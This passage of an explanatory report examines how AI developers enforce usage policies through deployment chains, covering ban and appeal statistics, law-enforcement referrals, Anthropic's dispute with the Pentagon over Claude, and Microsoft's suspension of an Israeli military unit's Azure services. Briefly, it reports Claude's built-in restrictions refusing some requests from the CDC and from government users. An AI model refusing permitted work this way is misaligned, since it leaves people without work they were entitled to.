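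A count of bans cannot show what share of users comply, because that also depends on how many users there are and how many violations the developer misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a developer's 100,000 users break a rule and the developer catches 20% of them, so it bans 200 accounts. A year later, only 500 of its 100,000 users break the rule, but better monitoring catches 60% of them, so it bans 300. Even if the developer published its number of users, readers would see the ban rate rise from 0.2% to 0.3% and could not tell that violations had halved.

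Appeals give a rough idea of how often Anthropic bans the wrong people. In the first half of 2026 it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed, up from 4% in the second half of 2024. If the bans nobody appealed were wrong just as often, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans were mistakes. The true number is probably much lower, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal.

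Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports in those six months to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of child sexual abuse material in the United States. About 84% came from comparing files with a database of known material. As in factory audits, the violations that are easiest to check make up most of the count. Anthropic describes this screening as covering its own services, so the figures are weak evidence of what people upload through other companies' products.

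The ban figures have the same limitation, because Anthropic does not separate people who use its own app from businesses that build on its models. If Anthropic banned an integrator with a million users, that would count as one account, and the figures would leave out any users the integrator banned itself. The total therefore covers only bans of Anthropic's direct account holders and cannot show whether integrators or routers enforce its policy further down the chain.

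OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. OpenAI says it makes a referral when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and that trained staff review what its automated systems flag. OpenAI did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests, which countries they went to or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

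One referral concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only his questions, without ChatGPT's replies. A developer's referral can therefore lead to consequences far more serious than a ban. But in this case OpenAI ran both the model and the app, so it could read the conversation and identify the account.

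OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. It has not committed to including the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country.

Developers also publish accounts of individual misuse cases. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked user had tried to use Claude to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. These accounts show how people try to get round the rules and that monitoring sometimes catches them. But developers choose which cases to publish, and they cannot describe the ones they missed.

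### What developers disclose about use after release

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the newest edition of Stanford University's measure of how much AI developers disclose, gave companies scores ranging from 14 to 95 out of 100. It added indicators on usage data and monitoring, and found that companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models after release and with what effects.

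Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that many of the least transparent areas have stayed that way for three years, and suggests that policymakers intervene. Scores may have fallen partly because the new edition of the index added several companies and new questions. The index measures what a company discloses, so a high score doesn't mean that its customers follow the rules.

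In a review by the non-profit Partnership on AI, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya looked more directly at enforcement. They assessed 13 developers using more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They rated the leading developers' progress on reporting incidents and disclosing policy violations "moderate" and the others' "limited". Both groups did better on sharing information about how people use their models.

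The review also notes that developers who host their own services can study how and why people use a model without compromising privacy. Anthropic did not have that advantage when the US military began using Claude.

### How Claude reached the Pentagon

Open Magazine's *AI, Arms & the First Amendment* reports that Anthropic formed a partnership in November 2024 with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. US defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude through Palantir that month. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partner platforms. These dates come from the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), an early ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's later lawsuit.

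The partner platforms agreed to a looser version of Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026, this version allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, according to the same court's final ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects a target and launches a strike by itself.

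The Pentagon received Claude under terms that Anthropic had agreed with other companies. A Pentagon memo refers to the terms of Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor". Anthropic also had a direct agreement, worth up to $200 million over two years, to help the Pentagon adopt AI.

Anthropic had almost no way to enforce the two remaining prohibitions. The district court described them as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and once a model was running on military systems, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic's main leverage was that it could refuse to provide the next model or sign the next contract.

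Built-in safeguards had more effect, but a safeguard that stays in place through the whole deployment chain can also block customers the developer wants to help. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners to give the agency suitable access.

### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

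In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" by the Pentagon, its contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans.

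The Pentagon held that the government decides, within the law, how the military may use its tools. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that other vendors did not raise them and would never have "veto power" over the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the official leading the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time for permission to make an exception. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage rules.

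Anthropic did not accuse the Pentagon of breaking either prohibition. It came closest to checking when an Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. *When the Court Said Orwellian*, citing Foreign Policy, links the incident to the use of Claude through Palantir in Venezuela. In its memo, the Pentagon treated the question as evidence of hostility because it came during active operations and concerned a use the Pentagon considered clearly permitted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

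In the clothing industry, campaigners want brands to ask their direct suppliers what is happening at the next factory down the chain. The Pentagon used a similar question from Anthropic to help justify excluding the company. The Pentagon was reasonably concerned that a supplier might withdraw its consent mid-operation, though Anthropic had no technical means of stopping Claude once it was installed.

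There is no public sign that Palantir checked the Pentagon's use of Claude against Anthropic's policy. It had little incentive to do so, since the Pentagon was its customer and reporting on the military could put far more of its business at risk than losing access to one AI model would.

### The "supply-chain risk" designation

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would either designate the company a supply-chain risk, implying that it endangered national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions, implying that Anthropic was essential to national security.

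Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, saying the company was trying to dictate how the military fights. The Pentagon had six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. In two formal letters dated 3 March, the Pentagon invoked separate laws that let it exclude suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate its systems. Anthropic challenged the letters in two courts, which have so far reached opposite conclusions.

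| | First law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Second law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion lawful, 25 September 2026 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had no real reason to expect sabotage. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also noted that Michael had written to Anthropic the day after the formal designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic welcomed the ruling and said it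 still wanted to work with the government.

The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gave more weight to the Pentagon's uncertainty. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the dispute over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. One of the three judges dissented.

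The second law's broader wording partly explains the different outcomes, but the judges also disagreed about the facts. Lin treated Anthropic's limits as contract terms that the company could not enforce technically. The D.C. Circuit considered Anthropic's contractual and built-in limits together and saw them as a reason to doubt the product. Both descriptions are partly right, because in the military's version of the model the two disputed prohibitions were only contract terms, while other restrictions were built in.

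Anthropic remained a supply chain risk after winning in California because the second designation was still in force, as Michael said in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

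The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. If the ruling survives, a developer that insists on limits for a government customer may risk exclusion from other government work. That would make developers more cautious about writing such limits.

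The government's ban also spread down its supply chain faster than usage policies usually do. By 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer had told officials to write the ban into all current and future contracts with defence suppliers. State Department staff received instructions to remove Anthropic as a subcontractor, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. Like a clothing brand, the government was the buyer and could threaten to withhold business. But federal agencies also answer to the president, so an ordinary buyer could do less.

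Anthropic could only refuse to sell. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the Pentagon could buy models elsewhere. Anthropic still had some leverage because the government valued its models. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and in April senior White House officials discussed working with the company on its newer model, Mythos. Even so, the Pentagon did not accept the two prohibitions.

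### The school strike in Iran

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The military was still using Claude, which was part of the Pentagon's targeting platform, Palantir's Maven system. One strike killed about 120 children at a school. In June 2026 Amodei said that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).

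Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November.

If a person chose or approved the target, the strike may have complied with Anthropic's policy, which prohibited only lethal action without human control and so could be obeyed without preventing a disaster. Anthropic cannot tell from its own records whether a person did so, because it could see neither the prompts nor Claude's answers. Even a record of human approval would not settle whether the strike complied, because the person might have examined the evidence for an hour or approved a recommendation in seconds.

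Investigators would need records from the Pentagon or Palantir, which may be classified. Clothing brands also often depend on a supplier's account of what happened further down the supply chain, but journalists and unions can talk to the workers. Outsiders have no comparable way to find out how a military unit used an AI model.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The chain was shorter in Microsoft's case. Microsoft owned the cloud platform, wrote the terms and supplied Israel's Ministry of Defense directly, so no intermediary could have ignored the rule or failed to pass it on.

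On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025) describes the report as a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to SecurityWeek, the Associated Press had reported earlier that year on the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure in the war.

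Microsoft's standard terms prohibited the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company announced a review on 15 August. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees on 25 September, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), explained that reviewers had not opened the ministry's files because Microsoft does not access customers' content in this kind of investigation. They had relied on Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents, emails and messages.

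These records supported parts of The Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions but continued other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

Billing records can show how much a customer stores and where, but not whether the files contain intercepted calls or ordinary military data. Microsoft therefore needed someone else to tell it what to look for. But its business records presumably existed before The Guardian published its report, and Microsoft might have been able to ask the ministry about an unusually large archive without reading any of it.

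Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic looked at how its customer used its technology. But Microsoft hosted its services, so it could switch them off once it decided that the customer had broken the terms. Anthropic lacked this power at the Pentagon. Developers that supply models to sensitive customers may therefore find it easier to keep the ability to suspend service than the ability to monitor use.

Microsoft's suspension came about seven weeks after The Guardian's first article, too late to stop the storage. BHRRC's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, which reproduces part of The Guardian's later report, says Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services, and JNS's *Microsoft cuts off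 Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* also names Amazon as the reported destination. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

If the data went to Amazon, Microsoft enforced its own rule without stopping the surveillance. The suspension probably still disrupted the unit's work, because the unit had to move a very large archive and lost some AI services. A factory that loses one brand's orders can likewise find another buyer unless the brands act together.

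### Cases that never become public

News reports and a lawsuit made Anthropic's dispute public, along with its contract terms and negotiations. People with inside information told journalists about the Microsoft case, and a consumer group exposed FoloToy. In the Microsoft and FoloToy cases, the supplier acted after outsiders had found the problem.

Readers cannot tell from the public cases how often developers detect violations themselves, because developers may stop violations without publicizing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers commit 1,000 serious violations in a year. Developers quietly stop 300, journalists expose 10 and nobody discovers the other 690. The public would read only about the 10 that journalists exposed, and the same would be true if developers had caught none.

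Whether a case becomes public also depends on who the customer is. Reporters have good reason to investigate armies and talking toys, but not a small company that uses Claude to reject job applicants without human review. A business that loses access for breaking the rules has little reason to announce it. The best-known cases therefore overrepresent governments and other customers that can resist enforcement or easily find another supplier. This may make developers look less able to enforce their rules on ordinary customers than they are.

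Developers' misuse reports have the opposite bias, because they contain only violations the company noticed. Collecting more cases of either kind would not produce a compliance rate.

To estimate how many of its business customers break its rules, a developer could choose 1,000 of them at random, have an independent reviewer check how each one uses its models, and publish the number of violators. If the reviewer found 30, the true rate among all business customers would probably be between 2% and 4%, not counting violations the reviewer missed. For customers whose content the developer has promised not to read, the reviewer could start with billing records and interviews, as Microsoft's investigators started with Microsoft's business records.
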